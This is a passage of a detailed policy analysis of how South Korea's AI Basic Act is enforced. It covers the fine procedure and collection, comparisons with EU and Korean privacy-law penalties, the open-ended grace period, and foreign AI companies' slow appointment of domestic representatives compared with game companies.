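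2. The company can submit a statement, or it can pay early for a discount of up to 20 percent, which closes the case. A fine of 20 million won would then cost 16 million.
3. If the company does not pay early and its statement does not change the ministry's mind, the ministry imposes the fine in writing.
4. If the company objects within 60 days, the fine loses its effect and the ministry must send the case to a district court within 14 days.
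5. The court makes its own decision on whether to fine the company and how much, up to the maximum in the Act. The company can appeal, and it does not have to pay in the meantime.

A company in a dispute is therefore better off with a fine than with a corrective order. It can delay a fine just by objecting, but it must obey a corrective order unless a court or appeals body suspends it.

Under the general law, an agency also cannot fine a company that acted without intent or negligence, or one that had a justifiable reason to believe its conduct was lawful. A foreign company might use the second defence if it thought its Seoul subsidiary's office counted as its own and so believed it needed no representative. That argument would have been more convincing before September 2025, when the ministry announced that companies such as Google and OpenAI would have to appoint a representative.

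Objecting to a fine may affect when a small foreign company must appoint a domestic representative. The International Trade Administration notes that a company may need one once the ministry has fined it for disobeying an order. If the company objects and the fine loses its effect, it is unclear whether the company must appoint a representative immediately or only after it loses in court. The second reading seems fairer, because the court might decide that the company should never have been fined.

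### When a foreign company does not pay

A company that misses the payment deadline owes an extra 3 percent of the fine, and then another 1.2 percent for each further month, for up to 60 months. On a fine of 30 million won, that is 900,000 won at first and 360,000 won a month afterwards. After five years the total debt would be 52.5 million won.

The ministry can seize the company's property in Korea the same way the state collects unpaid taxes. Money on its way to the company is probably the easiest to seize. For example, if a Korean payment firm collects subscription fees for a foreign chatbot, the ministry could seize those fees before they leave the country.

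A Korean subsidiary's property is harder to seize, because the subsidiary is a separate company and does not owe the fine. But if the subsidiary sells the parent's services and passes on the proceeds, the ministry could seize the money the subsidiary owes the parent. A law firm that only acts as domestic representative does not have to pay its client's fines.

The general law has stronger measures for persistent non-payers. Once a company has left at least three fines unpaid for more than a year, the authorities can restrict its business licences. A court can also detain the head of a company for up to 30 days if the company is able to pay but refuses. Neither measure would affect a California chatbot company that needs no Korean licence and whose chief executive stays outside Korea.

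The ministry would be unlikely to collect a fine through a Californian court either, because the statute under which the state's courts recognise many foreign money judgments excludes fines and other penalties. If the company has no assets in Korea, the ministry can only wait for some to appear, and its right to collect normally expires after five years.

A company that wants to keep earning money in Korea will probably pay its fines, because they are too small to justify avoiding Korean banks for years.

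### The fine as a share of revenue

A foreign company needs a representative once its annual AI revenue reaches 10 billion won, and the maximum fine of 30 million won is 0.3 percent of that amount. For a company at the other revenue threshold, 1 trillion won in total revenue, the same fine is 0.003 percent. The 140 million won for the company that broke nearly every rule would be 0.014 percent of that 1 trillion won.

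The fine does not depend on revenue, so it is a much heavier burden on a small company. A start-up with revenue of 300 million won a year could lose a tenth of that to a single maximum fine.

Korea has imposed a fine this small on a foreign AI company before. In July 2023, its privacy regulator fined OpenAI 3.6 million won for not reporting a leak of ChatGPT users' data in time.

### Maximum fines in the EU and under Korea's privacy law

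In comparing the Korean and European laws, Choi's article gives the EU AI Act's highest maximum fine, 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover. That maximum is for practices the EU bans outright, such as certain kinds of manipulation and social scoring, and the AI Basic Act has no list of banned practices. The EU's 3 percent maximum, which covers violations of transparency rules and of general-purpose model providers' duties, is a better comparison.

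The table shows what each maximum would mean for a company with worldwide revenue of 1 trillion won.

| Law and violation | Maximum | For this company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Basic Act, any of the three grounds | 30 million won | 30 million won |
| EU AI Act, transparency or general-purpose model duties | 15 million euros or 3 percent of turnover, whichever is higher | 30 billion won |
| EU AI Act, banned practices | 35 million euros or 7 percent of turnover, whichever is higher | 70 billion won |
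| Korean privacy law, ordinary surcharge | 3 percent of revenue | 30 billion won |
| Korean privacy law, repeated or grossly negligent breaches | 10 percent of revenue | 100 billion won |

For failing to give a notice, this company could therefore be fined 30 million won in Korea and a thousand times as much in the EU. The difference is smaller for small businesses, because the EU applies the lower of its two limits to them. A small company with revenue of 10 billion won could be fined at most 300 million won in the EU for the same violation, ten times the Korean maximum.

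이 and 남 (2026), in *EU AI법 집행 본격화*, report that since August 2026 the EU has been able to enforce its transparency duties and its rules on general-purpose AI models, and to penalise violations.

Korea's 10 percent rate comes from an amendment to the privacy law that the government has promulgated. According to The Korea Herald, the rate applies to repeated breaches and to breaches that a company caused intentionally or through gross negligence. The amendment also reduces surcharges for companies that have invested in protecting personal data. *개보위, 개인정보 보호체계 '예방 중심' 전환* (안, 2026) describes the privacy regulator's plan to also give reductions to companies that detect and report incidents quickly. A reduction is a real incentive when the surcharge could be 100 billion won, but halving a fine of 30 million won would not pay for much extra security.

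The privacy law also has small administrative fines. Its maximum for breaking the rules on domestic representatives is 20 million won, the same amount 이수경 gives for the AI Basic Act. But the AI Basic Act lacks the privacy law's surcharge. In August 2025, the privacy regulator imposed a surcharge of about 134.8 billion won and an administrative fine of 9.6 million won on the mobile operator SK Telecom after a huge data leak.

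### Whether such small fines can deter a large company

In *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, Min calls the maximum fine a "nominal sum" and argues that the privacy law is the only Korean law strong enough to regulate AI. Min wrote in 2025, when the decree was still a draft, and objected to the decree's narrow scope and the delay in imposing fines as much as to the size of the fines. *S Korea draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash*, from the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, reports similar complaints from other critics of the draft.

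Min is right that nobody at a company the size of Google will worry about 30 million won. But even a fine that is small compared with a company's revenue can work if the company expects breaking the rule to cost more than following it. By that measure, the fines are adequate for some duties and nearly useless for others.

Adding a sentence of advance notice to a sign-up page costs almost nothing. A company that expects even a 1 percent chance of a 30 million won fine faces an expected loss of 300,000 won, which is probably more than the notice costs. A company that still omits the notice has most likely overlooked the duty or thinks it does not apply.

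A representative costs more than a single fine. Suppose a law firm in Seoul charges 30 million won a year to act as a foreign company's representative, and the company expects at most one fine of 20 million won a year. The company saves money by paying the fine. If the ministry fined it twice a year, the fines would total 40 million won, and hiring the law firm would be cheaper. The financial incentive to appoint a representative therefore depends largely on how often the ministry is willing to impose the same fine.

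The ministry can presumably treat a failure that continues after a fine as a new violation. 이수경 describes the annex as covering third and later violations, which implies that repeat fines are possible. But each fine requires a new notice and another chance for the company to respond, and each can end up in court. Unlike some other Korean laws, the AI Basic Act has no charge that builds up until a company complies. To match a 3 percent surcharge on revenue of 1 trillion won, the ministry would have to impose the maximum fine a thousand times.

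The fines are weakest for the safety duties. A proper risk assessment of a frontier model requires a team of specialists and could easily cost hundreds of millions of won a year. A developer that refuses to do one risks a fine of 30 million won, and only after disobeying an order. The main reason to expect compliance is that developers of the largest models already have to do similar work for the EU, where the penalties are serious. Complying in Korea as well may add little more than the cost of translation and filing.

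Money may not be a foreign company's main concern. The ministry official whom Son quoted believes companies worry more about their contracts and international law. If so, a larger fine would make refusing more expensive but would not remove the reasons for it.

### Other kinds of pressure

A corrective order that suspends a service can cost a company far more than a fine. If a foreign service earns 50 billion won a year from Korean users, a one-week suspension would cost it about 960 million won, or 32 times the maximum fine of 30 million won. But the Act's only penalty for ignoring the suspension is another fine of up to the same amount, whereas disobeying a corrective order under Korean competition law is a crime. Orders under the AI Basic Act are therefore effective mainly against companies that want to be seen to obey the law.

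Publicity about a fine hurts some companies more than others. Most people who use a chatbot already know that it is AI, and few would stop using it because of a fine for a missing notice. A company that sells loan-screening software to banks has more to lose, because a bank may not want a supplier that has ignored an order on human oversight. However, the Act does not require the ministry to publish its fines, so the ministry would have to choose to publicize them.

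There is little evidence yet of how foreign companies will respond to fines. The ministry was not imposing any when 이나연 reported a low number of representatives in August 2026, so that number does not show that companies would ignore a fine of 20 million won.

Public procurement rewards compliance, because public bodies give priority to products with an impact assessment or a confirmation under the new scheme. This could matter to a foreign company that sells software to Korean hospitals or ministries, but it gives no incentive to one that sells only to consumers. The AI Basic Act does not bar companies fined by the ministry from public contracts.

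Min proposes relying on the privacy regulator, which has much stronger powers but can use them only where a company has mishandled personal data. A foreign company that trains its model on Korean medical records without a legal basis risks a surcharge, but one that doesn't label a realistic picture of an imaginary street has probably not broken the privacy law. Similarly, the competition authority can penalise a company for advertising its AI falsely, but not for failing to assess its model's risks.

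Lawsuits could eventually cost companies more than any of these fines. Korea allows class actions only in the securities sector, but The Korea Herald describes a pending bill that would extend them to all claims for damages, including claims for harm from before the new law takes effect. People would still have to prove their case. At a forum on 30 November, the lawyer 김하나 said that if a teenager died after conversations with a chatbot, the family would find it hard to show that the company was at fault and that its chatbot had caused the death. 김하나 wants companies to keep records of conversations and to bear the burden of proof.

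### Proposals to change the fines

Some of the political pressure has been to make the fines milder. At a parliamentary audit in October 2025, Hwang Jeonga, the lawmaker who had earlier tried to delay the Act, asked the ministry to relax the rules on fines and investigations, saying they could hold back the industry. According to Asia Business Daily, Hwang also suggested giving companies time to correct violations before fining them.

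That would mainly affect the two violations that carry a direct fine, since a company that receives a corrective order already has a chance to fix the violation. It would help a start-up that forgot to give advance notice, but it would also let a large foreign company go without a representative until the ministry noticed, then appoint one without paying a fine.

None of the nine amendment bills that 안 described in August 2026 would raise the fines, which have a maximum of 30 million won. Several would add duties or extend existing ones, for example through proposed rules for AI agents.

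Larger penalties are more likely to come from a separate planned law to protect users of AI services. The plan, which 서 reported on, includes surcharges linked to revenue for prohibited conduct and for disobeying corrective orders. Some serious violations would be crimes. The prohibited conduct would include exploiting users' vulnerabilities, making it hard to cancel a service, and distorting an AI system's answers for the benefit of the company or a third party.

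The second of those surcharges would fill a gap in the AI Basic Act, which fines a company only 30 million won for ignoring an order. But the surcharge would presumably apply only to orders under the new law, not to the science ministry's orders on labels or safety. 권은정, the law professor at Gachon University who leads the research group, said the new law should not lead to overlapping regulation or excessive sanctions. Under the plan, a company that had already taken equivalent measures under another law, such as the AI Basic Act, would not have to repeat them.

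The plan is still an outline. 신혜진, a prosecutor at the same forum, expected the ministries to spend years negotiating over new AI legislation.

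## The grace period: what is suspended and what is not

The science ministry has promised not to impose administrative fines under the AI Basic Act for at least one year from 22 January 2026. The Act's duties still apply during that time, so a foreign company that offered Koreans an image generator without labels last March broke the law, even though it faced no fine.

Korean officials call the grace period a *gyedo gigan*, or guidance period, in which an agency explains a new rule to companies before it starts punishing violations.

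| | Has the ministry suspended it? |
| --- | --- |
| Companies' duties, including appointing a representative | No |
| Administrative fines under the Act | Yes, until at least 22 January 2027 |
| Investigations and corrective orders | Yes, except in exceptional cases |
| Fines and surcharges under other laws, such as the privacy law | No |
| Lawsuits by people whom an AI system has harmed | No |

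*AI 사고, 과태료 3000만원이 문제가 아니다* (2026), in the Korean business newspaper 이데일리, warns companies to worry less about fines than about lawsuits. If a customer sues a company over something its AI did in 2026, the company cannot use the grace period as a defense, because it concerns only the ministry's own conduct. The customer might even use a breach of the Act as evidence of negligence.

### How the promise developed

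The ministry announced the grace period on 8 September 2025, when it presented its draft rules to the strategy council. According to Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion*, the ministry planned to respond to violations with corrective orders and administrative guidance before imposing fines. It had not yet decided how long the grace period would last.

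On 17 September the South Korean government set a minimum grace period of one year. Asia Business Daily reported that investigations and corrective orders would remain possible during that time, and that the length of the period might vary by industry and company size.

The Ministry of Science and ICT repeated the one-year minimum in its press release of 12 November, but was still collecting opinions on how the period would work and how long it would last. On 24 December it said it would finalise the decree without major changes. *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025) describes the promise made that day as a temporary suspension of fines "for serious violations". This wording is probably loose, since it would be strange to spare companies that commit serious violations and fine those that commit minor ones.

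The most important change came on 21 January 2026, when the ministry limited investigations to exceptional cases. In September 2025 it had planned to rely on corrective orders during the first year, but the new limit largely ruled those out too. The grace period became considerably more generous to companies, although its stated length was still "at least one year".

### "One year" and "at least one year"

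The grace period is at least one year, so it has no set end date. Companies know that fines could start on 22 January 2027 at the earliest, but not when they will start. If the period were exactly one year, the ministry could start imposing fines on that date without announcing anything further.

A foreign company budgeting for a Seoul law firm to act as its domestic representative cannot safely put off the appointment until the summer of 2027, because the ministry has not promised to suspend fines beyond January. It also cannot tell its board that fines will definitely begin that month.

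The ministry has kept to the longer phrase for the grace period. Yonhap's *AI기본법 후속 개정안 시행* (2026), a news agency report from July, says the government will run it for "at least one year or more", and 박 used almost the same words on 29 October.

### Does the promise have a legal basis?

Reports differ on whether the grace period is part of the enforcement decree. Yoo (2025), in *South Korea unveils draft AI decree*, writes that the decree suspends fines for at least a year. But in a press release from the same day, the ministry says it "plans to operate" the grace period, and the attached list of the draft decree's main provisions does not include it. The ministry was also still deciding how long the period would last, so the published draft probably did not contain the rule.

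The grace period is therefore almost certainly ministry policy. The ministry can extend it or end it early without asking the Cabinet or the National Assembly.

A company fined during the grace period would have no article of the Act or the decree to rely on. It would still have a good argument, because Korea's General Act on Public Administration requires agencies to protect people's legitimate and reasonable trust in them. The main exception is where doing so could seriously harm the public interest or someone else's interests. The ministry has publicly repeated its promise of a grace period for more than a year, so a court would probably find a company's trust in it reasonable.

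### Can the ministry fine a 2026 violation in 2027?

The ministry has promised not to impose fines during the grace period. It does not seem to have said whether it will later fine companies for violations that occurred during that period.

The general law on administrative fines would allow the ministry to fine a company after the grace period for violations that took place during it. An agency has five years from the end of a violation to impose a fine, and it applies the law that was in force when the violation took place. The duties in the AI Basic Act were in force throughout 2026. A company also could not claim that it reasonably believed its conduct was lawful, since the ministry has always said that the duties apply.

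In practice, the answer depends on the type of violation and on whether it continues.

| Situation | Can the ministry fine the company after the grace period? |
| --- | --- |
| A chatbot gave no advance notice from March to June 2026, and the company then added one | Legally yes, until June 2031, but it probably won't |
| A company needed a representative in 2026 and still has none in February 2027 | Yes |
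| A company's pictures had no labels in 2026 but have them now | No |
| A company receives a corrective order in December 2026 and misses its deadline in February 2027 | Yes |

The company with the unlabelled pictures is safe because it has already added the labels, which leaves the ministry nothing to order.

The chatbot company's position is less certain because the ministry can fine a company directly for a missing notice. The company could argue that a promise not to impose fines would mean little if the ministry could wait a year and then fine it for violations during the grace period. An earlier Korean grace period supports this view. When the land ministry began requiring people to report new housing leases in June 2021, it held back fines for a year, then extended the grace period three times. It began enforcing the rule in June 2025, and only for leases signed from then on.

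The science ministry does not have to follow that example. It could remove the doubt with a short statement that it will not fine companies for violations they correct before the grace period ends. This would also give companies a reason to correct violations in time.

### The case for suspending the duties

Much of the industry wanted the government to suspend the duties themselves. An April 2025 bill by the lawmaker Hwang Jeonga would have delayed enforcement by three years, to January 2029. Hwang also held a debate at the National Assembly with two industry groups, the Startup Alliance and the Korea Venture Startup Association, on how to balance promotion and regulation (Venture Square's *Startup Alliance Holds Discussion on 'AI Era'*).

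One argument for a suspension is that the Act came too early. Financial News' *Ten Days Before the Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a growing view that public debate on amending the Act should start the day it took effect, because lawmakers wrote it before they fully understood how fast AI would develop and how each industry would use it.

A second argument is that companies cannot comply with rules that do not exist yet. The final decree and guidelines came very late, as the strategy council complained. 박 reports that the ministry published two draft notifications, one in March on the duties of high-impact AI operators and one in July on the safety of high-performance AI, but had finalized neither by late October. Developers of the largest models have therefore had a binding safety duty for most of a year without binding instructions on how to carry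 it out.

Suspending fines also does little for companies that obey the law. Suppose two foreign start-ups sell hiring software in Korea. In 2026, one spends 50 million won on risk management and human oversight, and the other spends nothing. The grace period saves the first company no money, because it would not have been fined anyway. The second keeps its 50 million won and takes little risk. If the duties had been suspended, neither company would have had to spend the money.

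This is the best argument for a suspension, though it is also an argument for having no grace period at all.

### Why the ministry refused

The ministry rejected a suspension of the Act's regulatory provisions on 8 September 2025 and again on 24 December. Yoo (2025), in *South Korea rejects call for suspension of AI regulatory provisions*, reports that the ministry dismissed concerns that the Act would deter the domestic AI industry, and that its refusal left open the possibility of trade tensions with the United States.

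Its main reason seems to have been that the duties were already light. It told the strategy council that it had kept regulation to the minimum necessary and had clarified which companies and which AI the rules cover. It had also consulted a task force of more than 80 private experts and held 74 meetings, according to Asia Business Daily. Later that month, an official said the rules were meant to help the industry adapt, not to punish it.

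The ministry also could not suspend the duties on its own, because the Act sets the date they take effect. The National Assembly could have changed that date when it amended the Act on 30 December 2025, but it left the duties and the date unchanged. The amendment did include measures to prepare for artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks), according to *South Korea AI Basic Act amendment approved* (Yoo, 2025).

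Lawmakers seem to have lost interest in a suspension since then. None of the nine amendment bills that 안 described in August 2026 would suspend the existing duties.

### The objection that people go unprotected

Critics on the other side, such as Min, thought the ministry had already conceded too much. In their view, the Act gives people little protection even when the ministry enforces it, and the grace period removes most of that protection.

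Suspending fines probably makes little difference to someone an AI system has harmed, because fines go to the state and even the largest is small. Suspending most investigations matters more. If software unfairly rejects a loan application, the applicant usually cannot see how it reached its decision, but the ministry could demand the supplier's records. Without an investigation, the applicant has to find evidence alone.

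Ending the grace period would not fully solve this problem, because the Act has no procedure for compensating victims. 정준화, the parliamentary researcher, told the November seminar that the government should work out how to connect the Act with existing damages rules and with insurance (김). But 정준화 also opposed adding rules merely because someone expects a problem, and wanted lawmakers to assess a new rule's social and economic effects before passing it.

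The lawyer 강지원 said at the same event that companies should not use unclear criteria as a reason to delay risk management. Some companies are considering their own "medium-risk" category for services that are not high-impact AI under the Act but could still harm consumers. This is encouraging, but the decision is entirely up to each company.

### How the EU postponed its own rules

Facing a similar problem in 2026, the European Union postponed the duties for high-risk AI themselves, which the Korean ministry had refused to do. It did so through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law amending the EU AI Act. *EU 고위험 AI 규제 2027년 12월로 미뤘지만* (송, 2026) gives the new dates as December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, and August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027, so the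 delays are 16 and 12 months.

The EU postponed only some of its AI rules. The lawyer 이 points out that the duties to tell people they are dealing with a chatbot and to mark AI-generated content have applied since 2 August 2026, as planned.

The two methods produce nearly opposite results for the same foreign company.

| Conduct in December 2026 | South Korea | EU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A chatbot's provider does not tell users that it is AI | Violation, but no fine for now | Violation, and a fine is possible |
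| A supplier of fully automated hiring software arranges no human oversight | Violation, but no fine for now | No violation of the high-risk rules until December 2027 |

The EU's method gives companies more certainty because they know the new dates, and the authorities cannot punish them later for failing to meet a high-risk duty that did not yet apply. 송 cites an estimate that compliance costs 29,300 euros a year for each system, so a 16-month delay would also save the supplier of one hiring tool about 39,000 euros.

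The disadvantage of the European approach is that someone in Paris rejected by hiring software in 2026 cannot rely on the high-risk rules, while someone in Seoul can at least complain to the ministry about a violation. The Korean approach also lets the ministry order a supplier to correct a dangerous system without waiting for a date set in the statute.

The European Commission's main reason for the delay was that technical standards for high-risk AI were not ready. South Korea's two missing notifications create the same difficulty, which makes the ministry's decision to let all the duties start on time harder to defend. Suspending only the duties that still lacked detailed rules would have answered much of the industry's complaint and left the simple duty to disclose AI use in force.

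### The support desk

The ministry promised to use the grace period to help companies comply. It opened a support desk on 22 January 2026 at the offices of the Korea AI and Software Industry Association in Seoul (윤현성). It had also planned to help companies pay for verification, certification and impact assessments.

조벼리 reports that the desk had received 461 online enquiries by late September:

| Subject | Enquiries | Share |
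| --- | --- | --- |
| Transparency duties | 212 | 46 percent |
| Whether an AI system is high-impact | 117 | 25 percent |
| Everything else | 132 | 29 percent |

That is fewer than 60 a month, which is few for a law that covers every company offering an AI service in Korea. The figure excludes any questions that companies asked by telephone or took to their own lawyers. The low number may also mean that many small companies, Korean and foreign, do not know they have duties.

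The large share of questions about transparency is more surprising, because the transparency duties are supposed to be the simplest in the Act. Yonhap reports that companies are unsure how much they can use generative AI before they have to label the result, and whether the same rule applies if a person has edited or checked it. An online shop could reasonably ask both questions if it uses AI to draft a product description and an employee then rewrites it.

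Some companies acted before they faced the threat of fines. Yonhap reports that Naver, Kakao, SK Telecom, KT, LG Uplus and Upstage were setting up AI safety teams and risk management, and labelling more of their AI output. All six are Korean, and most are large. In the same report, Yonhap warns that the cost of compliance could keep start-ups out of the market.

### The guideline revision

The ministry has also started revising its guidelines on how to identify high-impact AI and what its operators must do. Seoul Shinmun reported in September that the ministry is aiming to publish the new version in January 2027, and will do so in the first half of that year at the latest, to reduce confusion in fields such as medicine and transport.

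If the ministry meets its target, companies will receive the new criteria in the same month that fines become possible, but if it takes until June, fines could start five months before companies have them.

This would not matter much for most duties on high-impact AI, because a corrective order has to come before any fine. The exception is the duty to give advance notice, where the ministry can fine a company at once. Suppose a foreign company supplies a Korean hospital with software that ranks emergency patients by urgency, and gives no notice because it wrongly concludes that the software is not high-impact AI. Fining the company would be unfair while the ministry was still rewriting the test that the company had misapplied.

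### What the Federation of Korean Industries wants

The Federation of Korean Industries, which represents large companies, sent the ministry 19 proposed changes in October. 박 describes several of them:

- **In-house AI.** The rules should treat AI for internal work differently from services for customers, unless it is high-impact. Companies in the same group should be able to share such a system without becoming operators, if they meet security and management requirements.
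- **Changed uses.** If one company turns another's general-purpose AI into high-impact AI, the company that changed the use should be responsible for managing the risks.
- **Information for customers.** Developers should have to give their business customers the details of their risk management, explanation and user-protection measures. In return, operators would no longer have to publish this material.
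- **Generative AI.** The definition should cover only AI whose purpose is to create things such as text, pictures and video.
- **Drug research.** The guidelines should state that AI for predicting toxicity before human trials, or for analysing research data, is not high-impact.
- **Missing rules.** The ministry should finalise the two notifications quickly.

The proposal on information for customers would affect foreign developers most. It would require them to cooperate, where the law now requires only an effort to do so. This would help a Korean bank that builds a lending tool on OpenAI's model. But the public would lose its only easy way to see how operators of high-impact AI manage their risks. The ministry could require developers to share the information and still make operators publish a summary.

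The federation fears that the current definition of generative AI could cover systems that only calculate a score or a probability, and so require their suppliers to label every result. That seems unlikely, because a credit score does not obviously imitate the data behind it. However, the definition ends with "other output", and clarifying it would burden no one.

None of the proposals that 박 describes would suspend the duties or lengthen the grace period. Large Korean companies now seem more interested in clear rules than in further delay.

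The legislative policy that the government's strategy council adopted on 6 November also aims to clarify existing standards for companies instead of adding duties. 김 reports that the council was responding to a sharp rise in bills mentioning AI, with lawmakers introducing 477 in about 29 months, compared with 170 in the previous Assembly's whole four-year term. The policy allows for quick legislation if misuse of AI actually threatens people's lives, safety or basic rights and existing laws cannot deal with it.

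### What happens after 22 January 2027

The grace period could end in January, less than seven weeks from now, but the ministry does not appear to have said whether it will end then, continue or be replaced by fines in stages. The wording 박 reported in October was still only "at least" one year.

An abrupt end seems the least likely of the three, because the ministry would then be fining companies while revising its guidelines, drafting amendments to the Act and possibly still working on the two notifications. Ending the grace period without first warning companies would also be hard to reconcile with the council's policy of making regulation more predictable.

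Extending the grace period would be the easiest choice, since it needs no new law and may not even need an announcement. The grace period for the housing lease rule was meant to last one year and lasted four. But each extension would give companies more reason to do nothing, and would put those that spent money on complying in the first year at a disadvantage.

Starting fines in stages would make more sense. The ministry raised the idea of treating industries and companies of different sizes differently in September 2025, so it could begin with large companies. It could also begin with duties that are clear without a revised guideline. For example, a chatbot company must tell its users that they are talking to AI, and a foreign company with revenue of 5 trillion won and no presence in Korea must appoint a representative. The ministry could wait to fine suppliers of high-impact AI until some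 months after it publishes the new criteria.

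## How foreign companies have complied, and the dispute over equal treatment

More than six months after the duty to appoint a domestic representative took effect, only one foreign company had fully met it. 이나연 reported in ZDNet Korea on 7 August 2026 that Anthropic had appointed a representative and reported the appointment to the science ministry. Google had filed its application but still had to supplement it, and OpenAI had not completed its report. No later count appears to be public, so Google and OpenAI may have complied since then.

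It is unclear whether OpenAI had no representative in August or had chosen one without telling the ministry. The ministry can probably fine the company only in the first case. Anthropic was the only company that had completed the process by then, so Microsoft and Meta had not, if the duty applies to them.

Anthropic, the newest of the three in Seoul, opened its office there on 17 June, when Chris Ciauri, the head of its international business, promised a local team for sales, technology, policy and operations (이나연, *앤트로픽, 한국 법인 본격 가동*, 2026). Google and OpenAI already had Korean subsidiaries in September 2025, so a lack of staff in Korea does not explain why they were slower.

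Google's application also suggests that the company is not relying on the argument that having a Seoul subsidiary exempts it from the duty, though it may only have wanted to avoid a dispute with the ministry.

### Reasons for the delay

이나연 reports two explanations from people in the industry, neither of which comes from Google or OpenAI by name.

The first is that the big companies had been discussing the Act with officials since before it took effect and had joined talks on how to improve it, so they did not regard a formal appointment as urgent.

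This may explain why the delay caused the ministry little practical trouble, but an informal channel does not help anyone outside it. Users cannot look up which official OpenAI's policy staff talk to, whereas the Act requires a company to publish its representative's name and contact details. Smaller foreign companies that meet the size tests may not have such a channel.

The second explanation is that some companies are timing their filings around possible rule changes. A company that hires a law firm this year might have to replace it with its own subsidiary next year. But a company that already has a subsidiary can avoid that risk by appointing it now, as Anthropic did, which would satisfy both the current Act and the main proposed amendment. Even a company that had to switch would only need to end a contract, write to the ministry and update a web page.

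The grace period probably matters at least as much as either reason, because a company that files late in 2026 pays no fine for the delay.

The ministry responds that working-level contact cannot replace the formal procedure. It regards the representative as the minimum needed for regulators and users to identify an official contact in Korea, and as a symbolic measure of whether the new system is taking hold. It planned to meet the main foreign AI companies before the end of 2026 to hear why they were late, explain the system's purpose and urge them to file. An official told 이나연 that the ministry would keep consulting the companies so that they could finish as soon as possible, but did not give a deadline.

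### The October audit

The National Assembly questions ministries about their work every October, so lawmakers had a chance to ask about the missing representatives, but other subjects took up most of the time. *독파모 공방에 정부 "사업 계속"* (안 and 서, 2026) describes a session on 6 October about data leaks, hacking at financial companies and the government's programme to build Korean foundation models.

At the closing session on 23 October, lawmakers questioned the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, morning and afternoon about the origins of a separate project to build frontier AI, according to 이경태 (2026), in *종일 프런티어AI 공방*. Bae called frontier AI a national strategic asset that Korea must secure. The ministry therefore has to persuade Google and OpenAI to file their papers while paying for Korean alternatives to their models. This makes it more important that it treat foreign and Korean companies alike.

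### The agency study and the Cho bill

The National Information Society Agency's study is supposed to make the representative system more specific. It will compare the AI Basic Act with Korea's privacy law, Network Act and E-Commerce Act, and with legislation in the EU, the United States and China.

The study is meant to lead to changes in the decree and the notifications. The government could change the revenue and user tests without the National Assembly because they are in the decree. But the exemption for companies with an office in Korea and the list of the representative's three tasks are in the Act itself. The government therefore could not use a new notification to require a company with a Seoul branch to appoint a representative, or to make a representative hand over documents in an investigation.

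Cho In-cheol, a lawmaker from the ruling Democratic Party, has proposed changing the Act. ZDNet Korea had reported in April 2025 that Cho wanted representatives of foreign platforms to bear more responsibility. The AI bill that Cho and others introduced in May 2026 would make three main changes:

- A company with a Korean subsidiary would have to give it priority as its representative.
- A company would have to report any change of representative.
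- It would have to designate a person in charge and keep a line of contact open at all times.

Digital Policy Alert's *Bill amending local operations requirement in AI Basic Act* describes what appears to be the same bill, dating it to 12 May and listing it as under deliberation. It says the bill would amend Article 36 and Article 43, which covers fines, so the bill would presumably attach a fine to at least one of the new duties.

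The requirement for a person in charge may be the most useful of the three. If a chatbot started giving Korean users dangerous medical advice on a Saturday night, a named employee who can wake an engineer in California might help the ministry more than a law firm's general telephone number. However, the larger weakness of Article 36 is that it does not require the representative to answer questions in a fact-finding investigation, and none of these changes would fix that.

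### What companies did under the privacy law

In the privacy regulator's 2025 survey, sixteen foreign companies with Korean subsidiaries had named someone other than the subsidiary as their representative, as the law allowed. 이나연 lists Google and other American companies among them, along with the Chinese robot vacuum maker Roborock and the online fashion retailer Shein. The companies that already used their subsidiaries were also a mix of Chinese and American. A rule that puts subsidiaries first would therefore affect companies according to how they organised their Korean business, not where they came from.

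A fixed deadline also seems to have mattered, since OpenAI updated its Korean privacy policy only one day before its deadline to switch. The AI Basic Act's grace period has no fixed end, so companies have no comparable date. If the ministry announced a date when it would start fining companies without representatives, several would probably file in the week before.

### What happened with foreign game companies

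Foreign game companies have had a similar duty since October 2025. It grew out of a dispute over *yeokchabyeol*, or reverse discrimination, in which Korean companies complain that Korean law treats them worse than it treats their foreign rivals. Korea had begun requiring game companies to publish the odds of winning items in loot boxes (purchases with a random result). 문영수 (2026) explains in *국내 게임 대리인 지정 실효성 강화* that lawmakers wanted foreign companies to have at least a contact in Korea whom the authorities could hold responsible.

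By July 2026, 80 of the 81 foreign game companies required to appoint a domestic representative had done so, according to 김세현 (2026), in *'해외게임사 국내대리인 지정', 시행 9개월*. The games regulator then carried out its first on-site survey. According to 정진성 (2026), in *게임위 "해외 게임사 80곳 국내 대리인 지정 위반 없어"*, the survey covered 80 companies and found no violations, no representatives that existed only on paper and none that the regulator could not reach. By October all 81 companies had appointed a representative.

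The AI results look poor next to this, though the science ministry has a harder task. The games regulator has a list of companies with the duty and can check them off. The science ministry has to apply a test based on AI revenue, which many companies do not publish, and a question about subsidiaries remains unsettled. The ministry could still list the obvious cases and ask each company for a date.

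김세현 reports that in July, when 99 percent of the game companies' representatives were in place, compliance with some other duties, including loot box labels, was still inadequate. An AI company could likewise appoint a representative in Seoul without labelling the pictures on its website.

The thresholds also left out most of the companies that had caused problems. At the regulator's audit on 12 October, the lawmaker Kim Jae-won presented figures on the foreign game companies that it had asked to correct violations over the previous three years. 곽민구 (2026), in *해외 게임사 국내대리인 제도 '구멍'*, gives the numbers:

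| Group of foreign game companies | Total | How many had the duty or a representative |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asked to correct a violation in the past three years | 277 | 40 on the list of companies with the duty |
| Received a corrective order | 18 | 2 had a representative |

The user test applies a threshold of 1,000 installations a day to each game separately, so a company with many small games can stay below it. One French company had received 22 correction requests over 19 games, and a Chinese company had received 30 over six games, although both fell outside the duty. Kim wants repeated requests to trigger the duty even for companies below the thresholds. Seo Tae-geon, who chairs the regulator, replied that the law does not yet let it take special measures against such companies.

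The AI Basic Act probably has the same gap. A foreign start-up with five image apps, each with 100,000 daily users, would have 500,000 combined, half the number needed to meet the user test. It could ignore several letters about missing labels and still not need a representative. Kim's proposal would work better than the Act's fourth test because it would give the regulator a contact before the dispute reached a fine.

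### The tougher games law

The National Assembly has already decided that appointing domestic agents was not enough in the games industry. On 1 October 2026 it passed an amendment that goes well beyond Cho's bill (곽민구, 2026, *해외 게임사 국내대리인 지정 실효성 강화*). The amendment will take effect six months after promulgation.

| | AI Basic Act now | Games law after the amendment |
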